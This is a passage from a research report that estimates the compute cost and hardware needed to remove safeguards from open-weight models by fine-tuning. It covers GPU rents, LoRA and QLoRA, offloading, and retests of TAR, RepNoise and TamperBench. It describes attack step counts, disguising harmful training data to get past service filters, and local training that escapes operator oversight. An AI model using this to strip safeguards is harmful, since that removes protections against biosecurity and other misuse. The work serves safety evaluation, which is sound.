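
Ornn's index uses completed trades, which show what people paid, instead of advertised prices, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, an investor in the company. But prices for short-term trades can swing a lot. The venture investor Tunguz noted that the B200's price on the index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. A comparison starting in March therefore makes the year's rise look much larger than one starting in January.

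EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour, while advertised rates had a median of $3.53. The estimate of $24 to $31 for a 10,000-step attack is based on these two prices. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to larger ones, which could well be cheaper per hour, so someone renting one processor for a day may pay closer to $3.53 an hour.

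The November figures are a little higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gave median advertised rates of $3.92 for the H100, $4.61 for the H200 and $7.99 for the B200. In the last week of the month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $2.95, $6.88 and $9.52 for the same three chips, but did not name its index.

Median prices also don't show how cheap some offers are. One provider in Sarı's November data offered H100s at a median of $1.79 an hour, and H200 listings ran from $2.09 to $13.78. Customers who let the provider interrupt their jobs typically saved 46% on chips of the H100's generation. This kind of rental suits a short fine-tuning run, which can save its progress and resume. Choosing the provider carefully can save more on a nine-hour job than the rise in rents since January has added.

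A low price doesn't help if no processors are available to rent, though. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, from a Chinese publisher of commodity prices, describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental in September and found no supplier, even though the highest price in the regional index was 87,000. A single processor for a day is probably easier to find than whole servers for months. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for 30% of H100 listings and 57% of listings for the RTX 4090, a consumer card.

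No index has become the standard. CF Benchmarks (2026) said it launched its own H100 index in July because there was no widely established reference price. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for oil and gas, has since announced daily assessments of U.S. rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Platts will assess on-demand and interruptible rentals separately, each in dollars per GPU-hour and in dollars per million tokens of output. Only the GPU-hour price is directly useful for pricing a training run, since the per-token price is meant for people who run finished models. The announcement included no prices.

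### Is the newest chip cheaper per FLOP to rent?

A training run may not cost more on a newer chip with a higher hourly rent, because the chip can finish sooner. At the 16-bit precision common in training, the B200 has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. If each chip runs at the same fraction of its peak speed, the B200 is cheaper per operation as long as its rent is less than about 2.3 times the H100's.

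The next table shows what 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, every cost would be 2.5 times as high, but the ratios between them would be the same.

| Prices from | H100 rent | B200 rent | B200 rent / H100 rent | Cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP, H100 | Cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, composite, around April 2026 | $2.82 | $3.68 | 1.3 | $0.79 | $0.45 |
| Silicon Data in Al Bayan, October | $2.77 | $5.86 | 2.1 | $0.78 | $0.72 |
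| Sarı, advertised, November | $3.92 | $7.99 | 2.0 | $1.10 | $0.99 |
| EconoTimes, late November | $2.95 | $9.52 | 3.2 | $0.83 | $1.18 |

In spring, renting a B200 was a much better deal than renting an H100, according to SemiAnalysis' figures. By October and November, its advantage had shrunk to 7% to 10% in two sets of prices, and in the most recent set the B200 cost about 40% more per FLOP than the H100. Renters were getting little or none of the improvement that buyers of Blackwell chips got, because in a shortage B200 owners can charge customers for most of the extra speed.

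Customers also pay for memory. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and it rented for more than twice as much in late November, according to EconoTimes. The extra memory is valuable to companies that serve large models to many users, but someone fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model may not need it. At those prices, a 10,000-step attack, which takes nine hours, would cost about $61 on an H200 and $26 on an H100 if both chips ran it equally fast.

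Comparing peak speeds probably makes the B200, the newest chip here, look better than it is, because a small training run may not keep it fully busy. But software that trains with lower-precision numbers could make better use of Blackwell chips like the B200. Either effect could exceed a 10% difference in rent per FLOP, so someone planning a run would need to time a few steps on each chip to know which was cheaper.

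### Consumer cards

Graphics cards made for games can also train models. In November, the median advertised rental price was $0.48 an hour for an RTX 4090 and $0.72 for an RTX 5090, according to Sarı. The H100 cost about eight times as much as the RTX 4090 in the same index, but its peak speed is only about six times as high (989 trillion operations per second against roughly 165 trillion). The RTX 4090 was therefore about a quarter cheaper per operation at peak speed.

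The RTX 4090's drawback is that it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 usually has 80. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model needs far more than 24, so the 4090's low price helps an attacker only if they use a method that saves memory. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes, which may be why its rent has risen so much. According to SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*, 256 eight-card servers with the 6000D, a restricted version of that card, were offered in China in October on a three-year contract that worked out at about 5.56 yuan per card-hour.

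Some people pay less than the market price. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* found a Chinese cloud platform charging 1.92 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090 and a university charging 1.2 yuan for the same GPU. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 27 cents and 17 cents. SMM attributes the difference to costs and subsidies. A rise in commercial rents may not affect students and staff with such access.

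Fine-tuning costs even less for someone who already owns a graphics card. At 40% utilisation, an RTX 4090 would take about 53 hours to do the computation for a 10,000-step attack, assuming the job fits in its memory. Renting the card for that long would cost $25, about the same as nine hours on an H100. If the whole computer draws 600 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour (both round guesses), an owner would pay about $6 for electricity.

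An owner who uses their card gives up the chance to rent it out, which some marketplaces allow, so higher rents do in principle raise the cost of using it. But most people with a gaming computer never rent out their card, and those who do forgo only about $25. The owner also doesn't benefit from better chips until they buy one, so their costs change mainly with the software and methods they use.

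The memory shortage affects people who still have to buy hardware. *Charts of the Week* reported that by March 2026, monthly contract prices for DRAM, the type of memory used in computers and graphics cards, had more than tripled, and producer prices for computers had risen by about 25%. The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. If its price rose in line with computers generally, a new one would cost about $2,500. Demand has reached old hardware too. iXBT noted in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* that the 32-gigabyte version of Nvidia's V100, a card nearly ten years old, was selling at a premium of around $200.

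Higher card prices make it harder to buy a GPU, but people can still rent one. An RTX 5090 rents for $0.72 an hour, so its original price would pay for almost 2,800 hours, or nearly four months of continuous use. Someone planning only a few attacks would be better off renting, unless they also want the card for something else.

### Higher rents on small budgets

The 2026 rise means it isn't safe to assume that costs will fall in any particular year. The annual decline factor is the number by which a cost is divided each year, so a factor below 1 means the cost is rising. Epoch AI's estimate gives a factor of 1.49 for purchases of new chips from 2023 to 2025. SemiAnalysis' prices give about 1.26 for one-year H100 rentals from early 2023 to October 2025. On Ornn's index, H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, which would make the factor about 0.74 if they then stayed level until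 January.

A developer who had used the 49% figure in January to predict an attacker's costs in October would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the change, at least for an attacker who rents. But rental prices fell for more than two years before this shortage, so a developer who assumed that 2026 conditions would last could overestimate an attacker's later costs if data-centre operators catch up with demand.

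For the budgets that researchers have tested, though, even a large percentage change in price is a small sum. According to Silicon Data, the price of an hour on an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to $2.77 in October, which raised the computing cost of a 10,000-step attack from about $18 to $25. An extra $7 is unlikely to deter a serious attacker, particularly when the text for the attack might cost thousands.

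Higher GPU rental prices matter more to someone who wants to train a model of this size from scratch without the filtering than to someone who fine-tunes one. Repeating the original training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens would take about 16,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That would have cost roughly $32,000 in January and $44,000 in October, and the extra $12,000 might well stop a small group. An attacker with $500 for computing could have afforded about 280,000 fine-tuning steps in January and 200,000 in October, both far more than the 10,000 tested.

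## How far have efficient training methods lowered the hardware needed?

Efficient training methods have reduced the equipment needed to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model from two data-centre processors to one gaming card. A model ten times that size used to need more than a dozen data-centre processors, but a single workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory can now be enough. These methods save far more memory than computation, so they let more people attempt tampering but hardly change the price of a run on rented processors.

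### Where the memory goes

Running a model takes about two bytes of memory per parameter, or 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about eight times as much, because the program keeps several other numbers for every weight it changes. Most programs use mixed precision, which means 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for the bookkeeping. With Adam, the most common rule for updating weights, the memory adds up as follows:

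| What the program stores for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient (how much the error changes when the weight changes) | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't erase small updates | 4 |
| A running average of recent gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Adam uses the two running averages, called the optimizer state, to smooth the updates and give each weight its own step size.

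At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least two 80-gigabyte H100s. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 H100s. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the 32-bit copy. That lowers the totals to 84 and 840 gigabytes, so the smaller model still doesn't quite fit on one H100.

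These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that are kept for computing gradients. The memory they take up grows with the number and length of the texts in a batch. Discarding activations and recomputing them when needed saves memory but increases computation by about a third.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning uses 16 bytes of memory per weight, 14 of which are needed only to update the weight. LoRA saves most of those 14 bytes by not updating the original weights.

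A model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and adds two thin ones beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so the model can compute with

W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scaling number. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only A and B, which hold 131,072 numbers between them, or less than 1% of what W holds. Afterwards, one can add the product to W and get an ordinary model file of the original size.

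The 16 in this example is the rank. It limits how complicated the change to W can be, since every change must be a combination of 16 patterns. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory.

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on a model with 396 million parameters and trained about 8 million new ones, or about 2% as many. The share is usually smaller in larger models. If it is 0.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights take up 14 gigabytes of memory, and the new parameters, with their gradients and optimizer state, take up about 0.6.

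QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, the program divides the weights into small blocks and keeps a scaling factor for each block. It chooses the 16 values to fit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to have. To compute each layer, the program expands that layer's weights to 16 bits, then discards the expanded copy. The thin trained matrices stay in higher precision so rounding doesn't erase small updates.

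The next table assumes that the new matrices hold 0.5% as many parameters as the model. It leaves out activations and QLoRA's scaling factors.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per parameter | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, 12 bytes per parameter | 84 GB | 840 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights in 16 bits | 15 GB | 146 GB |
| QLoRA, frozen weights in 4 bits | 4 GB | 41 GB |

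Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU in 24 hours. The frozen weights, stored at half a byte each, take up 32.5 gigabytes, which leaves about 15 for everything else. They put the requirement for ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the same model at more than 780 gigabytes. That is 12 bytes per parameter, the same minimum that Yuan and colleagues use.

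In March 2024, LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning program, added support for training a 70-billion-parameter model on two 24-gigabyte GPUs, according to the change log in *Unified Efficient Fine-Tuning of 100+ LLMs*. The largest drop in hardware requirements for models of this size therefore came before O'Brien and colleagues published their 10,000-step result in 2025. A developer releasing a model in 2025 could have taken this drop into account.

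### Memory savings and time savings

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. By the rule of thumb for FLOP, training takes six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction, two to pass the error back through the layers, and two to calculate a gradient for each weight. LoRA skips the last two for the frozen weights, so it saves about a third of the computation.

Someone short of memory will probably also discard activations and recompute them, which adds two operations per parameter per token. This brings a LoRA run to six, the same as full fine-tuning on a machine with plenty of memory. An attacker who fits a run onto a small GPU may therefore need at least as much computation as one who rents two H100s and trains every weight.

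Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't reduce the number of operations, and expanding them for each layer takes extra time. QLoRA can therefore be slower than plain LoRA on a GPU with enough memory for either. On a smaller GPU, QLoRA may be faster than the alternatives because it avoids moving weights in and out of the GPU's memory.

Doing arithmetic with fewer bits per number can save time, which storing numbers in fewer bits cannot do directly. The H100's listed peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers. But only the multiplications in a run speed up. If they take 80% of the time and 8-bit arithmetic halves that, the whole run takes 60% as long. On those assumptions, the $24 to $31 cost of a 10,000-step attack would fall to between $14 and $19.

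There is good evidence that models can learn with low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications in the original training of its 671-billion-parameter V3 model. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, and its test scores came close to those of an 8-bit run. Both were long training runs by expert teams, and a short fine-tuning run by an amateur might not go as smoothly. The graphics card also has to support the format. An RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, lacks circuits for the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used.

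### Training from ordinary memory

Offloading gets around the limits of a card's memory by keeping most of the numbers in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much easier to expand. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory on the card, while a server can hold several thousand gigabytes of ordinary memory. But the card has to wait whenever the data it needs hasn't arrived.

Yuan and colleagues keep all the weights, gradients and optimizer state in the computer's main memory and send the model to the graphics card one layer at a time. While the card computes with one layer, the computer copies the next layer to it and copies gradients back. Turning off this overlap between copying and computing cut speed by 31%. The computer's main processor updates the weights, so the optimizer state never has to move to the card.

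Large batches matter here because the amount of copying doesn't depend on how many tokens the card processes per layer. With a few dozen tokens the card would be idle most of the time, but with tens of thousands the computation takes at least as long as the copying.

The researchers could train models with up to 120 billion parameters without LoRA, using one H200 GPU and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. The largest was gpt-oss-120b, one of the open-weight models for which OpenAI published its worst-case tests. *Horizon-LM* (2026), a paper from two months earlier, gives the same upper limit, but its code comes from the same GitHub account, so it probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

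Training in this way doesn't seem to reduce a model's performance. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.99%, compared with 88.91% to 88.97% when fine-tuned with three other systems.

The researchers wanted to help people without large clusters. They cite a survey of 167 American universities in which only two had more than one H100 per student. But an attacker can use the same software, which works the same way whether a biology text is for a student's project or for tampering.

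### How long 300 million tokens take

The table below shows how long it would take to train a model of about 7 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, about as many as a 10,000-step attack on a filtered model uses. The first four rows use speeds that Yuan and colleagues measured for full fine-tuning with offloading on a 7.6-billion-parameter model. The last two are estimates for a model with exactly 7 billion parameters, based on peak speeds and the rule of thumb.

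| Processor | Utilisation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, gaming card, 24 GB | 25% | 4.5 days |
| RTX A6000, workstation card, 48 GB | 36% | 2.8 days |
| A100, data-centre processor, 80 GB | 41% | 30 hours |
| GH200, an H100-class processor with 480 GB of ordinary memory | 29% | 14 hours |
| RTX 4090, gaming card, 24 GB (estimate) | 25% to 40% | 53 to 85 hours |
| H100, 80 GB (estimate) | 40% | 9 hours |

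The H100 estimate assumes that the job fits in the GPU's memory, for instance because the attacker uses LoRA. If a single H100 with offloading ran at the GH200's speed, a full fine-tuning run would cost $38 to $49 at October's rental prices instead of $24 to $31.

The RTX 3090 result matters most because many people already own this older card. Four and a half days is slow, but an owner can leave the computer running that long. The run costs about $13 in electricity, assuming the same power draw and electricity price as in the earlier RTX 4090 example. A run of 8 million tokens, roughly the size of the attacks in the revised TAR paper, would take about three hours.

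Newer software has sped up training only modestly on this card. With DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, an older offloading system from Microsoft, the same 7-billion-parameter model ran at 78% of MegaTrain's speed, so 300 million tokens would have taken just under six days. On an A100, MegaTrain was 3.6 times as fast as ZeRO-3 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 12 times as fast for a 14-billion-parameter one. MegaTrain's developers ran these comparisons and tuned the older systems themselves. Still, the results suggest that recent improvements have mattered most for models that didn't fit comfortably before, and that someone with a gaming card could already fine-tune a small model.

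The main obstacle to full fine-tuning on a gaming computer may be its system memory (RAM). Yuan and colleagues report using 57 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model, but at their own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter it should need about 91. The reason for the difference is unclear, so it would be safer to plan for the larger number. Many gaming computers have 32 gigabytes or less, so they would need a memory upgrade for full fine-tuning, though not for QLoRA. At the $5 to $12 per gigabyte that the researchers list for server memory, 96 gigabytes would cost about $480 to $1,150, and the memory shortage of 2026 may have raised that considerably.

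### The largest models

DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up more than 1,300 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so LoRA alone doesn't make it possible to fine-tune the model on a small machine. HPC-AI, which sells cloud computing, says that fine-tuning it with LoRA and no offloading takes at least 24 H100s, and describes even that as a nearly tenfold reduction.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its experts, the parts that only some tokens pass through, hold most of the weights but do relatively little work per token. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration*, a set of developers' notes, describes a system that therefore keeps the experts in ordinary memory and runs them on the main processor, while the graphics cards handle the rest of the model. In the developers' test, the cards needed 70 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with a theoretical 1,400 gigabytes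 for the whole model, and the computer needed another 1,200 to 1,300 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

According to the notes, this is possible with two to four RTX 4090s. But the test machine had a server processor and two cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, twice the standard amount. The test used 70 gigabytes, so two standard cards, with 48 gigabytes between them, couldn't have run it. The project page for the software, KTransformers, lists four RTX 4090s and about 80 gigabytes for the same model, which is more realistic.

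The system processed about 40 tokens per second, so training on 300 million tokens would take 86 days and training on 8 million would take just over two. The developers' tests used at most 20,000 examples, and fine-tuning in one test raised V3's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions from 58% to 79%. Short runs on such a machine can therefore change a very large model's behavior, although the developers present these tests only as evidence that the system works.

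The 86 days may already be out of date. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1* announced a rebuilt version that trains 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, another older system, and needs half as much ordinary memory as its predecessor. Because the speed comparison is with different software, it doesn't show how much faster the new version is than the old one. KVCache-AI also warns that the gains depend on the model, hardware and length of text. For example, its earlier notes give a 14-billion-parameter model's speed as 530 tokens per second in one place and 228 in another.

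Renting would be much quicker. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter, 24 H100s running at 20% of peak would get through 300 million tokens in about four hours. That would cost roughly $260 to $330. The 1,250 gigabytes of ordinary memory needed for offloading would cost $6,000 to $15,000 at Yuan and colleagues' prices, not including the cards or the rest of the server. Offloading a model of this size makes sense mainly for people who already have such a machine or have a reason not to rent, as somebody planning to remove a safeguard may well have.

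### What researchers paid

Estimates based on peak speeds can miss practical costs, so the two projects below are included as examples of what ordinary fine-tuning has cost in 2026. Neither was an attempt to break a safeguard.

Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They paid $88.60 for 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s, including setup and downloads. That is 81 cents an hour, compared with a median advertised price of 48 cents in November, which suggests that advertised prices understate the final bill.

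The main experiment took only 45 of those hours. The rest went to pilots, follow-ups and preparing training data. The main experiment's roughly 110 training runs, of 1,818 steps each, cost an average of about 32 cents per run, including scoring. But each step took less than a hundredth of the computation of a step in the attacks on the filtered models, because it covered at most about 4,100 tokens, an eighth as many, and the model had about a seventeenth as many parameters.

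In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, closer in size to those in tampering studies. They trained the models to resist jailbreaks, stop agreeing with users' mistakes and mention safety hazards. For most of the training they used Tinker, a managed service from Thinking Machines Lab. The customer supplies the data and the training program, and the service runs the computation on its own processors.

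Three of their runs cost $1.73, $4.51 and $17.34, on models with 4, 20 and 8 billion parameters respectively. The 20-billion-parameter run cost less than the 8-billion one partly because the larger model is a mixture-of-experts model, and partly because the 8-billion model wrote three answers to each prompt instead of one. The cheapest run took about 30 hours, which would have cost at least $82 on a rented H100. Tinker charges by the token, so its customers don't pay for time when the processors are idle or serving somebody else.

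The training in the study cost about $140 in total on Tinker. The study also lists roughly 110 hours on H100s and H200s without a price, mostly for testing the models and training simulated attackers. At $2.74 an hour, those hours would cost about $300, more than twice as much as the Tinker training.

### Who can refuse the job

A managed fine-tuning service reduces the labour of an attack as well as the hardware needed, because the customer doesn't have to set up processors or make a large model fit on them. It also gives the operator a chance to stop the attack, because the operator decides which models to offer, can inspect the training data, and can close an account. The operator can also keep records for an investigation.

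These controls are imperfect. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for testing safeguards, reports that people can disguise harmful training data to get it past the filters of fine-tuning services for closed models. A service for open-weight models would face the same problem. An attacker who has to get past a filter still runs some risk of being noticed.

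A company that rents out bare processors has less control because it typically doesn't look at what the customer trains. It can check who the customer is and notice unusually large orders, but a nine-hour job on one H100 would hardly stand out.

Memory-saving methods matter most for safeguards when they let an attacker fine-tune a model on their own computer, where no operator can refuse the job or watch it. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model used to require processors that few people had at home, so most attackers would have had to go through a rental company, a university or an employer. With QLoRA or offloading, they no longer need to. Hossain and colleagues name LoRA among the methods that make tampering more accessible.

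### Whether a LoRA step is worth as much

All of this makes a step of LoRA easy to run, but it may achieve less than a step of full fine-tuning. LoRA saves about a third of the computation per step, so it uses more computation in total if it needs more than one and a half times as many steps. For some tasks, it may never reach the same result.

In their main comparison, Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than LoRA when the models trained only on the labels. They had fixed the learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights, in advance. When they searched for the best rate for each method on one of their two models, the difference disappeared, with LoRA scoring 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%.

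An attacker could do the same search, but it would add to the cost, and LoRA was more sensitive to a bad choice of learning rate. At five times the preset learning rate, LoRA's score on the validation data fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still scored 83.2%. An attacker using LoRA may therefore need more trial runs before one works.

Classifying prompts is also fairly easy to learn. For harder material, Alderete and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Biderman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on code and mathematics. LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, whether the model learned from large amounts of plain text or from instructions with answers. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only for training on instructions.

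LoRA may lower the barrier more for some safeguards than for others. Getting a model to stop refusing is more like training it on instructions, because the model already has the knowledge and only its way of responding has to change. Restoring knowledge that developers filtered out is more like training on plain text, where LoRA did worse. A test on mathematics doesn't show how large that disadvantage would be for dangerous subjects, but the result is a reason not to assume that the cheapest method would certainly work when estimating the cost of an attack on a filtered model.

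An attacker can train all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on a gaming card in a few days, without relying on LoRA. The largest models can't be trained this way. KVCache-AI's tests of V3 on a machine with a few gaming cards used only LoRA, so an attacker without access to a cluster may be limited to what LoRA can teach the model.

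## Does the number of steps needed stay the same after release?

The smallest number of steps that would undo a safeguard doesn't change after release, because the weights don't change. But nobody knows that number. People know only the fewest steps any attack has needed so far, and that count can drop suddenly when somebody tries a different method.

The price of a step and the number of steps both enter the circumvention cost. The price can go up as well as down, but the best-known number of steps can only fall:

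best-known steps = the fewest steps used by any attack that has worked so far

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a safeguard can be lower than the budget used in testing. If 28 attacks all fail at 500 steps, a 29th might need only 50.

### Retesting two safeguards

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) retested TAR and an earlier safeguard called RepNoise, and later work on this problem builds on that retest. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected version of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

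Qi and colleagues reran the RepNoise attacks with the developers' code, data and settings. They changed only the order of the training texts, which the original code had kept fixed, and tried five random orders. In two of the three settings, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

They did the same with three of the attacks from the TAR paper. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks left that score unchanged and the third raised it to about 45%. In the retest, the highest-scoring of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, not far below the original model's score of about 70%. The published scores fell within the wide range of the new ones, but the original test was a single draw from that range,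 and its result favoured the safeguard.

Suppose an attack works one time in five. A developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and three runs will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An attacker can keep trying until it works, which takes five runs on average. Qi and colleagues estimate that a typical 1,000-step attack on TAR takes about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That would take 37 minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation and cost $1.70 to $2.20 at October's prices, so five runs would cost about $8 to $11.

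Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks generally succeeded more consistently with a standard training program than with the developers' own. A minor adjustment to one unreliable attack made it work every time without changing the number of steps, the FLOP or the dollar cost.

The first public version of TAR also scored above 45% when the researchers changed the format of the questions, with no fine-tuning. The second version fixed this, but it often answered harmless biology questions with gibberish and scored 4.8% on a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

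The TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach with one dataset. Two attacks of another type succeeded in both groups' tests but made up only 7% of the average, even though an attacker would simply use one of those two.

Qi and colleagues compare durability claims to the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a model would have to list the attacker's tools as well as the number of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues studied only two safeguards and accept that both may still raise costs for some attackers.

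### How many steps later tests needed

The lead developer of RepNoise has since published much lower step counts for his own method. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied a range of safeguards to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the steps needed to restore its biosecurity score under five attack settings. The table lists five of the safeguards. In the four faster settings, the attacks restored the scores to between 61% and 67%.

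| Safeguard | Steps needed in the four faster settings | Result in the slowest setting |
|---|---|---|
| ELM, an unlearning method | 20 to 33 | 61% after 120 steps |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 23 to 40 | 56% after 510 steps |
| Circuit breaking | 23 to 33 | 60% after about 300 steps |
| RepNoise | 30 to 40 | 47% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 66 to 126 | 31% after 510 steps |

TAR withstood 510 steps in the slowest setting but an average of 66 in two of the others. Someone who had tested it only in the slowest setting could have reported just the first figure.

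Rosati and colleagues also explain in mathematical terms why this kind of protection is fragile. The number of steps that training needs depends on two quantities. One is the distance d between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants. The other is the curvature L, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. High curvature forces the training program to take smaller steps. For ordinary training, the worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to

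(L × d)²

and for the best possible method that uses only slopes, in proportion to

d × √L

A defender can't easily increase the distance, because a trained model is already close to weights that would suit most related tasks. Curvature is easier to increase. Rosati and colleagues devised a way to raise it without changing the model's answers, and applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Multiplying L by 100 would multiply the number of steps by 10,000 in the first formula and by 10 in the second.

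But they also prove that an attacker who knows enough can defeat a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down. The work needed to restore normal speed grows only in proportion to the model's size. They still recommend such methods against accidental damage, but think that resisting a deliberate attacker will require methods that do more than slow training down.

A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues describes the same pattern across the field. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the review, developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that state-of-the-art safeguards resist several hundred.

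### What a search over attacks finds

TamperBench, the toolkit that Hossain and colleagues first released in February 2026, searches over attack settings instead of running a single attack. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. The nine kinds of tampering they used ranged from harmless fine-tuning that weakens a safeguard by accident to deliberate attacks. For eight of the nine, a program tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, using earlier results to choose later combinations.

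Among the trials in which the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by no more than a tenth, they then picked the one that made the model most harmful. Without this limit, the search can select a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help much. The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

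All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under their most effective attacks. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the defended models. But even before tampering, the TAR model got only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. In smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, harmfulness reached 0.88 and 0.93, so greater size didn't seem to protect them.

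Hossain and colleagues also tried seven defences on three models, with similarly poor results. In one experiment, they tuned the Booster defence against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. On one model, this reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 however they tuned the defence. A paper that reported only the first result could have truthfully claimed impressive durability.

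### Who pays for the search

Searching makes an evaluation much more expensive. TamperBench's main experiment includes 40 trials of each of eight searched attacks on each of 21 models, or 6,720 runs in total. The longest trials on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $3 to $4 each at October's H100 prices, so 40 trials would cost at most $124 to $160, excluding the computing needed to score the results.

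An attacker also has to search, but can stop at the first success, whereas an evaluator who finds nothing has to keep going to be confident in the safeguard. Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so settings that work on one copy should work on the others. If the first attacker shares those settings, the next can skip the search and pay for a single run of $3 or $4. If the first attacker shares the modified model, later users don't need to fine-tune.

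For a group of n people who share their results, the computing cost per person is roughly

cost of one run + (cost of the search / n)

If 100 people use the settings found by a $160 search, the search cost averages $1.60 per person. An estimate of circumvention cost that includes the full search may be right for the first attacker but far too high for later ones. A new model may need a new search, though, because settings that work on one model can fail on another.

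Fine-tuning steps may not be the right thing to count. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that some safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning were weak against cheaper tampering that needs no training.

### The case for filtering and for standard tests

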